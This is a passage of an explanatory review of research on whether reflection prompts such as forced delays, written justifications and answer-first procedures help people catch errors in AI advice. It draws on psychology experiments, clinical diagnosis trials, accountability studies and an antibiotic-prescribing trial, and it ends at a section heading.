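# Do prompts to pause and reflect improve human judgement of AI outputs?

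## What reflection prompts are and how to tell whether judgement improved

People who get advice from an AI often accept it when it is wrong. To address this, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, built two interfaces for a task in which a person who wants to eat fewer carbohydrates looks at a photograph of a meal and swaps one ingredient for a better one. One interface shows only a message that the AI is processing the image for thirty seconds, then shows the AI's suggestion. In the other, the person picks a replacement unaided, then sees the AI's suggestion and may change the answer. A designer could also make the person write down a reason before accepting the suggestion.

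Each of these steps is a reflection prompt, a part of an interface that asks or forces a person to think before responding. Psychologists and clinicians tested such steps long before anyone used them with AI advice. Reflection prompts are relevant to human oversight, the task of checking an AI's outputs or actions and stopping or correcting the bad ones. A useful prompt would help people catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting its good work.

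### The devices

Two older terms, nudge and friction, overlap with this one. A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that alters behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the word popular in 2008. Friction is extra time or effort that a designer deliberately adds to an action. The thirty-second wait is both, since it adds time but leaves the person free to accept the advice at the end. Many nudges involve no reflection; a default option, for example, works largely because people leave it alone. Results about nudges in general therefore may not apply to prompts that demand thought.

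Researchers have tried four main kinds of reflection prompt. A forced delay prevents the person from responding for a period, with no further instruction. Decision justification requires the person to write down reasons for an answer, which someone else could then read. In an answer-first procedure, the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation and may then revise it, so their first answer is independent and can be compared with the AI's. The fourth kind is a specific question about the output, such as which source supports a figure in a draft, which directs attention to a place where there might be an error.

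In studies of AI advice, reflection prompts are usually called cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements that a doctor rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. These all act at the moment of decision, whereas a course on common diagnostic mistakes acts beforehand. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes cognitive forcing functions as obstructions that slow the user down.

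### Why thinking longer should help, and when it cannot

The rationale for reflection prompts comes from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, habitual mode (System 1) and a slow, analytical one (System 2). The usual demonstration is the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents at once, but the correct answer is five. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, gave this problem to 391 undergraduates, and 259 gave the tempting answer. In the original form of the theory, System 2 monitors what System 1 produces and corrects its mistakes. Later versions allow that fast answers are often right and slow ones sometimes wrong.

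Buçinca and colleagues apply this to AI advice. They argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead follow or reject it based on a general impression of how good the AI is. Adding an explanation may make this worse, because people take its presence as a sign of competence and never examine what it says. On this account, an interruption should break this habit and get people to look at the case in front of them.

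All of this assumes that the person could find the error by thinking longer. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) shows how that assumption can fail, using a famous problem about Linda, an outspoken woman who once joined anti-nuclear protests. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. Someone who knows that rule may catch the mistake on a second look, but someone who doesn't may just apply the faulty reasoning "more diligently and carefully". Lawson and colleagues sort people into experts who see the answer immediately, people who lack the rule, and people who know it but need time to retrieve it. Only the last group can benefit from a pause, and how many of an AI's reviewers belong to it will vary by task.

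A pause cannot give reviewers information they lack. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. A doctor who has never heard of a disease will not think of it during a time-out. Similarly, rereading an AI's invented citation will not reveal that the cited paper does not exist, though a search would. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with various kinds of AI help. On the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led to overreliance. Even the search results and quotes alone stopped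 helping once the raters had more practice.

The right remedy may depend on why people accept bad advice. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish people who misjudge how often the AI is right from people who have a fair idea of its record but don't work through the case at hand. Telling people how accurate the AI is might fix the first problem, and cognitive forcing might fix the second if people lack motivation.

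Shaw and Nave (2026) make a more radical criticism of the theory in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They argue that dual-process accounts wrongly assume that all thinking happens inside the head, and they add AI as a "System 3". They call adopting its answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), their three experiments covered more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials. The data can still be useful to readers who doubt that a chatbot should be classed alongside intuition and deliberation.

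### Overreliance, underreliance and accuracy

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting or changing one that is right. A prompt that merely makes people more suspicious will tend to reduce the former and increase the latter, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) names cognitive forcing functions as an example of this trade. A single formula keeps track of both:

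accuracy = (1 − e)·a + e·r

Here e is the AI's error rate, a is the share of correct final decisions when the AI is right, and r is the share of correct final decisions when the AI is wrong. Underreliance is 1 − a. Overreliance is 1 − r if there are two possible answers. With more than two, a person can reject a bad suggestion and pick a different wrong answer, so r can be smaller than the share of bad suggestions rejected.

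In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants solved problems in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Some participants had a chatbot that the experimenters had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was accurate (a) and 31.5% when it was faulty (r). Both figures include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chatbot. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, which puts overall accuracy at about 51%. If it had been wrong one time in ten, with a and r unchanged, overall accuracy would have been 67%. An overall accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI was wrong.

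A reflection prompt can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong, first without the prompt and then with it.

| | Without prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that stay right (of 900) | 855 | 792 |
| Wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects (of 100) | 30 | 60 |
| Correct final decisions (of 1,000) | 885 | 852 |

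The prompt doubles r, from 0.30 to 0.60. It also lowers a, from 0.95 to 0.88, and because right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, accuracy falls from 88.5% to 85.2%. The reviewer catches 30 more errors and spoils 63 more good outputs. A study that reported only overreliance would call this a success. (With a less reliable AI the same two changes could pay off.)

The AI alone would have scored 900. A reviewer improves on the AI only when they correct more errors than they spoil good outputs (e·r > (1 − e)(1 − a)), and neither column of the table meets that condition. Teams of people and AIs often fail to improve on the AI alone. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual labels contradict each other in such cases. In the left-hand column, the reviewer accepts more wrong outputs (70) than they spoil right ones (45), which looks like overreliance, but they would have done better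 by always following the AI, which looks like underreliance. Guo and colleagues instead look at cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's, and measure separately how often the person sides with the AI and whether they do so in the right cases.

The formula treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is often wrong. In the example, the prompt would be worth having if a missed error did more than about twice as much damage as a spoiled good output (63 divided by 30 is 2.1). The formula also needs answers that are clearly right or wrong. Most experiments have used such answers, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes, but a letter drafted by an AI can be sound in one paragraph and misleading in the next.

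### Time, effort, disagreement and correctness

Someone testing a reflection prompt can record how long people took, how much they felt they had reflected, how often they disagreed with the AI, and how often their final decisions were correct. These measures are easy to confuse, but only the last one shows whether judgement improved.

Time is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor proxy for accuracy. Among the students Stupple and colleagues tested, time spent on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated only weakly with correct answers (0.18). In one question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and students have to work out when it covered half the lake. Those who answered correctly (47 days) took a median of 28 seconds, while those who gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one (24 days) took 51. Some people who think for a long time lack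 the knowledge they need, and others may be justifying their first guess.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found something similar among 117 medical residents, who took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over incorrect ones. The comparison was within each resident, so the difference can't simply be that better doctors are faster. But it doesn't show that slowing down does harm, because hard cases take longer and also produce more errors. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, warn against inferring a mental process from a response time for much the same reason. To find out what a pause does, researchers need to impose one in an experiment.

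Felt reflection is what people report about their own thinking. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures perceived critical thinking as one of its outcomes. Such reports help predict whether users will tolerate a device, but they are weak evidence of good judgement. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose.

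How often a person disagrees with the AI is a better measure but still ambiguous, since they can disagree in the wrong places. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy can vary at the same rate of agreement. If an AI is right on two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions and a person follows it two thirds of the time, the person's accuracy is 100% when they override only wrong answers and 33% when they override only right ones.

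What a study can show about correct decisions also depends on how it reports them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) observes that some studies only compare the joint accuracy of person and AI with that of the person alone, which hides whether a or r changed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured more than agreement with the AI, and found that 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Ten of the 22 measured how often people switched from their own wrong answer to the AI's right one, which partly fills the gap. Still, it is easier to learn from this literature whether a device reduced overreliance than whether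 it increased underreliance.

### When a positive result is informative

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and one of Guo's co-authors, asked in an April 2022 blog post how much anyone learns when a prompt raises accuracy. She had noticed the same kind of solution in research on misinformation, AI advice and computer security, and her first reaction was disappointment: "all you have to do is interrupt people to improve their decisions?" If an interruption is enough, the participants probably weren't deliberating to begin with, and the researchers were wrong to assume they were. The result then mostly reflects inattention in that experiment, and researchers learn little from it about the harder problem of people who think carefully but from mistaken beliefs.

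She did not dismiss such studies, since asking people to stop and think may well have a large effect compared with the alternatives, but she thought it better to credit the interruption than a fancy explanation display that happened to come with it. A follow-up under the post, apparently also hers, proposes treating the effect of a bare interruption as a baseline, an estimate of how much paying attention achieves by itself, and comparing more elaborate aids against it. One commenter replied that interrupting oneself isn't so easy, and recalled driving 45 minutes to work without paying attention to anything. That seems right, and it is a reason to build the interruption into the interface, but it doesn't affect her point about inference. If people judge an AI's output better when asked a pointed question about it than when given no prompt, the question may only have made them pay attention.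 To show that its content mattered, an experiment also needs a group that gets an equally long pause and no question.

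## Does a forced pause by itself improve reasoning?

Hullman proposed finding out what an interruption achieves by itself, and it helps to start with studies that don't involve AI. Psychologists have given people reasoning problems and made some of them wait, explain themselves or do a short training exercise. Many of the older experiments can't show whether waiting helps, because they compared people who had to wait with people who had to hurry. If the people who waited did better, waiting could have helped them or hurrying could have hurt the others. Researchers need a control group that works at its own pace to distinguish these effects.

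### Short delays against other techniques

Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol (2020) recruited 1,748 UK residents online for *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, which had two control groups. Participants took the Cognitive Reflection Test 2, a newer version of the test with four questions that depend more on careful reading than on arithmetic. For example, if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The tempting answer is first, but the correct answer is second.

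The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups. The delay group saw the words "Carefully consider your answer" and a timer counting up, and were told to think for at least 20 seconds per question. The memory group began by writing four sentences about a time when careful reasoning had led to a good outcome. The justification group had to submit an explanation of at least one sentence with each answer. The training group practised on three trick questions (one asks how many of each animal Moses took on the ark, though the ark was Noah's), read an explanation of the bias behind each, and summed up what they had learned. A fifth group did the training and then justified their answers. Of the two control groups, one just took the test and the other first described an object in four sentences, in case writing by itself made a difference.

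Compared with people who simply took the test, the delay and the memory exercise each had an effect of 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Justification had an effect of 0.47, training 0.52, and the two together 0.54. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is how much individual scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On this test, 0.5 is roughly half a question more out of four, and the delay group averaged about 2.4.

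This was a weak test of delay, however. The software let people answer early, and 45% of the delay group did so at least once. Those who always waited scored 2.70 and the rest 2.02, but that gap doesn't show that waiting works because, as Isler and colleagues point out, people who think carefully are also more likely to follow instructions. The 20-second delay also added little time, since most people spend nearly that long on a question anyway. The delay group took 91 seconds over the four questions, and the control group that had done the same writing exercise took 77, a difference of less than four seconds per question.

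Two of the three researchers fixed the first of these problems in a larger experiment, published in 2022, with 3,667 people. This time, one group had to wait 10 seconds before submitting each answer, and another had to wait 20. The experiment tested eight reflection techniques in all, including paying people £0.20 per correct answer and a version of the training without the detailed explanations or the writing. The test had five questions: the three original Cognitive Reflection Test problems, a logic problem with a believable but wrong answer, and a question like the one about Linda. The control groups averaged 2.24 correct answers.

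| Technique | Effect in 2020 (d) | Effect in 2022 (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.05 (20 seconds, possible to skip) | None detected (10 or 20 seconds, enforced) |
| Recalling a time when reasoning worked | 0.05 | None detected |
| Instruction to rely on reason | – | None detected |
| Payment for correct answers | – | 0.18 |
| Written justification | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Short training | – | 0.31 |
| Longer training | 0.52 | 0.58 |

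The enforced delays didn't improve reasoning either. People typically took 20 seconds per question with the 10-second delay and 28 with the 20-second delay, so not everyone submitted as soon as they could. The instruction to rely on reason changed how much people said they had reflected, but not how many questions they got right.

The follow-up also included people who answered twice. They were supposed to give their first answer within five seconds, though most took longer, and then had at least ten seconds to reconsider. Their scores rose substantially from the first answer to the second, with an effect of 0.51. But their final answers were no better than those of the control groups, who had answered once at their own pace. Reconsidering only made up for the harm done by rushing the first answer, which would have been easy to miss without the control groups.

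Justification did work in both experiments, though its effect fell by more than half in the second. The details don't fit the usual theory very well. If writing down a reason makes people notice and override a tempting first answer, tempting mistakes should become rarer. In the follow-up, the drop in tempting mistakes was too small to be reliable, and what clearly fell was the number of other mistakes, which look more like carelessness or confusion. Justification is also slow. In the 2020 experiment it took people 250 seconds to get through the four questions, over three times as long as the control groups, so the extra time might account for some of the benefit. (These participants had little reason to expect anyone to challenge their reasons, which could matter a good deal.)

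Training gives better evidence that extra time isn't the main cause of better reasoning. In the 2020 experiment, trained people took 82 seconds over the test, about as long as the control groups, and still scored half a question higher. They had spent several extra minutes on the training beforehand, but they didn't need longer on each question. The practice questions resembled the test, so some of the gain may be skill at spotting trick questions, and it is unclear how well the gain would carry over to other work. In the follow-up, the trained groups also saw "Pause and reconsider your initial answer" on every question. That may have helped people who had just learned what to look for, even though "Carefully consider your answer" didn't help people who only had to wait.

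### A full minute

Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024) had more success with a longer delay in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*. They gave 598 people an online, six-question version of the test, with the three original problems and three less familiar ones. One group couldn't enter an answer for 60 seconds, another had to answer within 30 seconds, and the rest worked at their own pace. Their regression implies that people got about 43% of answers right at their own pace, 49% after the delay and 36% under time pressure.

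The strength of this evidence depends on whether one analyses individual answers or each person's total score. If each answer is treated as a separate observation, the benefit of the delay is clear (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if the delay did nothing). But six answers from the same person aren't independent, because someone who is good at these problems will tend to get several right. When Bilancini and colleagues compared total scores, the result was borderline (p = 0.060).

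They also report that the delay helped men but not women, though the evidence for this difference is too weak to rely on. The delay raised the odds of a correct answer by a little over half among men and by about 7% among women, and the increase among women was well within the range of chance. The comparison by gender was exploratory and not preregistered. More importantly, when the researchers tested directly whether the effect differed between men and women, the difference was also within the range of chance. A result can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when both groups respond in the same way.

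The delay seemed to work here but not in the two earlier experiments, and the obvious possible explanation is that it was longer. A minute is about three times as long as people spent on each question of the newer test without a delay, so it gives them spare time. The type of question may matter too. Someone who doubts that the ball costs ten cents can use the minute to check the sum, but the question about the race involves no calculation. Question type can't be the whole explanation, because the 2022 test included the arithmetic problems and its delays still failed, though they were much shorter.

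The difference between the two results may also be due to chance. Converted to Cohen's d, the difference in total scores that Bilancini and colleagues found is about 0.19, with a margin of error of about 0.20 either way. The 2020 estimate is 0.05, with a margin of about 0.17. A true effect somewhere around 0.1 would be compatible with both. In either case, the benefit looks small to a designer for the time it takes, because even the favourable estimate is a gain of six percentage points for a minute of waiting per question. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 200 outputs a day would spend more than three hours waiting.

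### What the person has to know

Instructions can also slow people down. Lawson and colleagues gave 1,706 people 12 statistical reasoning problems, two for each of six well-known biases. They told a slow group to reflect deeply on each problem and a fast group to give the first answer that came to mind. The slow group typically took 41 seconds per problem, the control group 33 and the fast group 25. Accuracy was 61.6%, 58.9% and 52.2% respectively. Hurrying clearly reduced accuracy. Slowing down raised it by less than half as much, and this gain was statistically significant in only one of the five main analyses. The gain also shrank once the researchers accounted for who knew the rules that the problems required, because the slow group happened to know slightly more of them.

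At least a day before the main test, everyone had answered two simple questions about each rule. In the control group, people who got neither question right for a rule solved 26.5% of the matching problems, while those who got both right solved 68.5%. This gap of 42 percentage points is far larger than any effect of the instruction to slow down. Some of it must come from general ability, since knowing an unrelated rule also predicted success. But the gap for unrelated rules was smaller, about 31 points, which suggests that knowing the particular rule matters as well.

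One of the 12 problems shows why. It describes Bill, who is 34, intelligent, but unimaginative, compulsive and generally lifeless, and who was strong in mathematics at school but weak in social studies. People have to rank several statements about Bill by how probable they are, including these:

- He works as an accountant.
- He plays jazz in his spare time.
- He works as an accountant and plays jazz in his spare time.

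Suppose two people both first think that Bill sounds like an accountant and nothing like a jazz musician. From most to least likely, they would rank accountant first, accountant who plays jazz second, and jazz last. The interface then makes them both wait a minute.

The person who knows the rule uses the minute to check the ranking against it. Accountants who play jazz are a subset of people who play jazz, so the combination can't be more probable than playing jazz (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Someone who doesn't remember the formula can count instead. Of 100 men like Bill, perhaps 40 are accountants and 10 play jazz, so at most 10 can be accountants who play jazz. The person then corrects the ranking by moving the combination below jazz.

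The person who doesn't know the rule uses the same minute to reread the description. Bill still sounds like an accountant, so "plays jazz" still fits badly, and "accountant who plays jazz" fits better because the accountant half sounds like him. The person reasons carefully but still gets the ranking wrong, and may well be more confident in it after checking it against the description twice. A second minute wouldn't help, but a hint to count how many of 100 such men fit each statement would.

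To test whether people knew this rule, Lawson and colleagues used a simple question about whether a man who likes darts is more likely to miss with his first throw, to be wearing a red sweater, or both. The question includes no personality sketch to mislead people, so those who have some grasp of the rule tend to get it right.

Lawson and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from this, that an instruction to slow down mainly helps people who know the relevant rule. They found that the instruction was no more useful to those people than to people who didn't know the rule. Knowing the rule did make a bigger difference for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of the disposition to reflect. So the experiment supports the claim that reflection depends on knowledge, but not the claim that asking knowledgeable people to reflect will improve their answers. Perhaps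 people who know the rule and are inclined to check already take the time they need, and an instruction doesn't make anyone else inclined to check.

Paying people for correct answers has similarly limited effects. A bonus of $0.50 for a correct answer to a randomly chosen problem raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Lawson and colleagues also describe an experiment in Nairobi in which participants could earn the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. They took substantially longer, which suggests that they were trying, but their accuracy hardly changed on most of the tasks. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the share of correct answers rose from about 35% to 48%. This fits the argument about knowledge, since most people can do the addition and subtraction that the bat-and-ball problem requires, and those who get it wrong do so because they didn't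 check.

Lack of knowledge can't explain everything, though. Practically everyone knows what second place means, so a pause should be especially likely to help with the question about the race, but the 20-second delay made no difference to scores on that test. A plausible reason is that a blank delay gives no hint that anything is wrong. Someone who is satisfied with "first" has no reason to reconsider and will probably just watch the timer. If so, a pause helps only when the person is able to find the error and something prompts them to look for it.

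### Doctors who slow down

Medical trials are a better guide to skilled work than puzzles are, because doctors bring years of training to each case. Later papers on AI advice also cite some of these trials as support, but the trials differ a lot in what they tested.

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) come closest to testing a plain request to slow down. They gave 20 computer-based cases to 204 second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The reflective group took 89 seconds per case, compared with 69 for the quick group, and diagnosed 45.0% of cases correctly, compared with 44.5%.

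Taking an extra 20 seconds to be careful made no measurable difference to accuracy. The study had weaknesses, because the groups came from different years and the researchers didn't assign residents to them at random. It also had no group without instructions and didn't make anyone wait. But accuracy was below 50%, so there was plenty of room to improve. Residents who scored higher on the national licensing exam were also more accurate, as one would expect if most errors came from not knowing enough about the case.

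*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of teaching medical students habits of mind, such as looking for a second diagnosis after finding a first. The trial divided 191 students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation into 145 who learned these strategies and 46 who didn't. In the exam at the end, two cases had more than one correct diagnosis and two had an uncommon diagnosis that a student might overlook in favour of a familiar one. Two further cases checked whether the training made students search too much, which is the medical counterpart of underreliance. The training didn't work, which is evidence against expecting people to interrupt themselves after a course. The trial didn't test interruptions by a screen, so it has little bearing on whether those help.

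A mnemonic is partly a lesson and partly an interruption. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, by O'Sullivan and Schofield, reports a randomised trial of "SLOW", a mnemonic meant to get doctors to slow down and think about the case. The trial used online cases and ran between January 2017 and September 2018. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, a later proposal for improving diagnosis, the mnemonic made no difference to diagnostic accuracy.

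The most encouraging evidence is in a 2016 review by Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*. It covers 28 studies with 2,732 participants, mostly students or junior doctors, and the results depend heavily on how specific the intervention was. In seven studies, people were simply told to reason in a particular way, for example thoughtfully or by listing clinical features, and five of these found no reliable difference between groups. In two other studies, people had to consider alternative diagnoses, and accuracy improved in both. In another, it helped doctors to reconsider their diagnosis with a misleading detail removed from the case, but not to be merely warned about misleading details.

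Guided reflection, in which the doctor works through a case in a fixed series of steps, had the most consistent record. All five studies of it found some benefit, although one found it only for complex cases and results for students were mixed. Overlapping teams ran four of the five. Some comparison groups were also told to diagnose quickly or go with their first impression, which raises the same problem as in the psychology experiments. If hurrying makes diagnoses worse, reflection will look better against a hurried group than it would against doctors working normally.

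The review also includes two smaller results about the role of knowledge. In one study, a checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy over intuitive reasoning, but a checklist of cognitive biases did not. The first may remind doctors of a diagnosis they failed to recall, while the second only tells them to think better. In another study, a general checklist helped only when participants could look at the case again.

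Researchers still disagree about whether doctors' errors come mostly from lacking knowledge or from misusing it. Lambe and colleagues cite data from internal medicine suggesting that most cognitive errors there come from putting information together badly, not from ignorance. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, disagrees, arguing that errors come from both fast and slow thinking because the doctor fails to access the right knowledge. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, likewise conclude that research on diagnosis doesn't support the advice to correct intuition with slow analysis. Norman co-wrote that paper, so it isn't an independent judgement of the trials he and Sherbino ran. The disagreement matters because a pause gives a doctor another chance to put the facts together but doesn't supply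 missing knowledge.

A compromise would be for doctors to slow down only for the cases that need it, but they would have to recognise those cases. The residents whom Staal and colleagues tested could do this to some extent, since they were more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their incorrect ones. But they said they would have liked to consult another source in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Residents who were more confident overall were also barely more accurate than the rest.

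Extra time may still matter. Lambe and colleagues note that guided reflection also makes people spend longer on a case, and that researchers had yet to separate the effect of the structure from the effect of the time. One study in their review made a start by comparing medical students who reflected freely on a case with others who had cues to follow or a worked example of reflection to study. Both kinds of guidance led to more accurate diagnoses than free reflection did.

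## Having to give reasons that someone else may read

In the experiments by Isler and colleagues, people reasoned better when they had to write down a reason for each answer, even though they had little cause to think that anyone would challenge it. At work, others can often challenge a written reason. Colleagues consult a doctor's notes, for example, and an auditor may go through a loan officer's files. People who give reasons in these settings are accountable, meaning that they expect they may have to justify their judgements to others. This gives them a motive to think harder, but also to write whatever the reader would like to see.

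### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and if they don't know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and judge how people reached a decision rather than how it turned out. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people have to respect the audience, and that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

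The condition about timing comes partly from one of Tetlock's early experiments, on a murder trial, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises. People who read the evidence tended to give too much weight to whatever came first. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict avoided this mistake, but those who found out after reading the evidence did not. They had already interpreted the later evidence in light of their first impression and could only defend the result.

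In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to explain their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative, or of unknown views. Everyone also wrote down their thoughts about each issue, either before or after stating an opinion. Raters scored how well these notes recognised different sides of the issue and related them to each other. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric got the lowest score, while someone who was torn between horror at some crimes and fear of executing the innocent scored higher.

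People who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards them, which is the easiest way to avoid an argument. People who didn't know the audience's views thought about the issues in more complex ways, apparently because they were anticipating objections. But if they had already committed themselves to an opinion, being accountable led them to put their effort into justifying it, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. The experiment doesn't show whether accountability improves judgement, because there is no answer key for the death penalty and complex thinking can still lead to wrong conclusions.

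More careful thought doesn't always lead to better judgement, even where there is a right answer. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite studies in which accountable people made better-calibrated probability estimates, and others in which they were more easily distracted by barely relevant information. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces a bias only if the bias comes from neglecting relevant information or not attending to one's own reasoning, which may explain some of this variation. Accountability doesn't give people a statistical rule or medical fact they don't know.

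The preference for judging process over outcome is more controversial. People who answer for outcomes can suffer for bad luck, so they may stick with the consensus or manipulate the measure. Tetlock and Mellers cite managers at Heinz, who changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth because they got bonuses only if earnings rose every year. However, people who answer only for process may put their effort into looking rigorous, and the procedure can become a ritual. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a study of forecasters, people who answered for both process and outcome made more accurate forecasts than those who answered for process alone, although process accountability helped people share what they knew. This supports checking outcomes when they arrive quickly and often, as in forecasting tournaments, but a person who reviews an AI's work may never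 find out which of their decisions were wrong.

Accountability does not always improve judgement. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither kind of accountability significantly improved people's moral judgements. It also cites a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly with who demanded the account and how.

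### Doctors who had to justify antibiotics

The main field test of written justification took place in ordinary medical practices. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, which cause colds, flu and most cases of acute bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried to change this in an 18-month trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). They randomly assigned each practice to receive one or more of three interventions, or none, and taught all the clinicians the prescribing guidelines, including those in the control group.

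The first intervention, suggested alternatives, listed non-antibiotic treatments in the electronic health record. In the second, peer comparison, doctors got a monthly email comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the best performers' rates. In the third, accountable justification, doctors who were about to prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic were asked to type a reason.

*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, a review of such trials, describes the justification prompt used in an earlier pilot study. An alert summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis and asked the doctor to type a reason for prescribing antibiotics. It warned that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".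 A doctor who cancelled the prescription didn't have to give a reason.

The table shows the percentage of visits for these infections in which doctors prescribed antibiotics. The last two columns come from a follow-up in the year after the interventions stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports this follow-up, which covered 7,489 visits. The trial and the follow-up estimated rates separately, so their figures for the end of the trial don't quite match.

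| | Start of trial | Month 18 | Follow-up: start | Follow-up: one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1 | 13.1 | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

Prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with accountable justification than in the control group, and by 5.2 points more with peer comparison. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference of about 5 points with suggested alternatives was not.

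The control group's fall of 11 points was larger than any of these effects. A commentary from the American Academy of Family Physicians mentions the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed. The lesson on guidelines and the existing trend may also have contributed. Such background changes can be large. In the pilot study by Persell and colleagues, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, and the researchers couldn't link the fall to any of the three interventions. Without a control group, someone testing the justification prompt could easily have credited it with the entire fall.

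The trial also offers a rough version of the comparison Hullman wanted, between a bare interruption and a more demanding one. Suggested alternatives and accountable justification both showed doctors a message as they prescribed, but only accountable justification included a request for a reason that colleagues could read. It did better by only about two points, so a good part of its effect may have come from the interruption.

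Most of the benefit of justification disappeared after the prompts were removed. Within a year, doctors who had used them went from prescribing 8.1 points less than the control group to 1.6 points less, which was not a significant difference. Doctors who had received peer comparison emails went from 9.4 points less to 5.5 points less, which was still significant. The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts were gone, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. *Persistence of Social Norms Feedback on Postsurgery Opioid Prescribing Behavior* similarly found that feedback about prescribing norms still reduced excessive opioid prescriptions a year after it stopped, by about as much as before.

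### Better judgement or protecting a reputation

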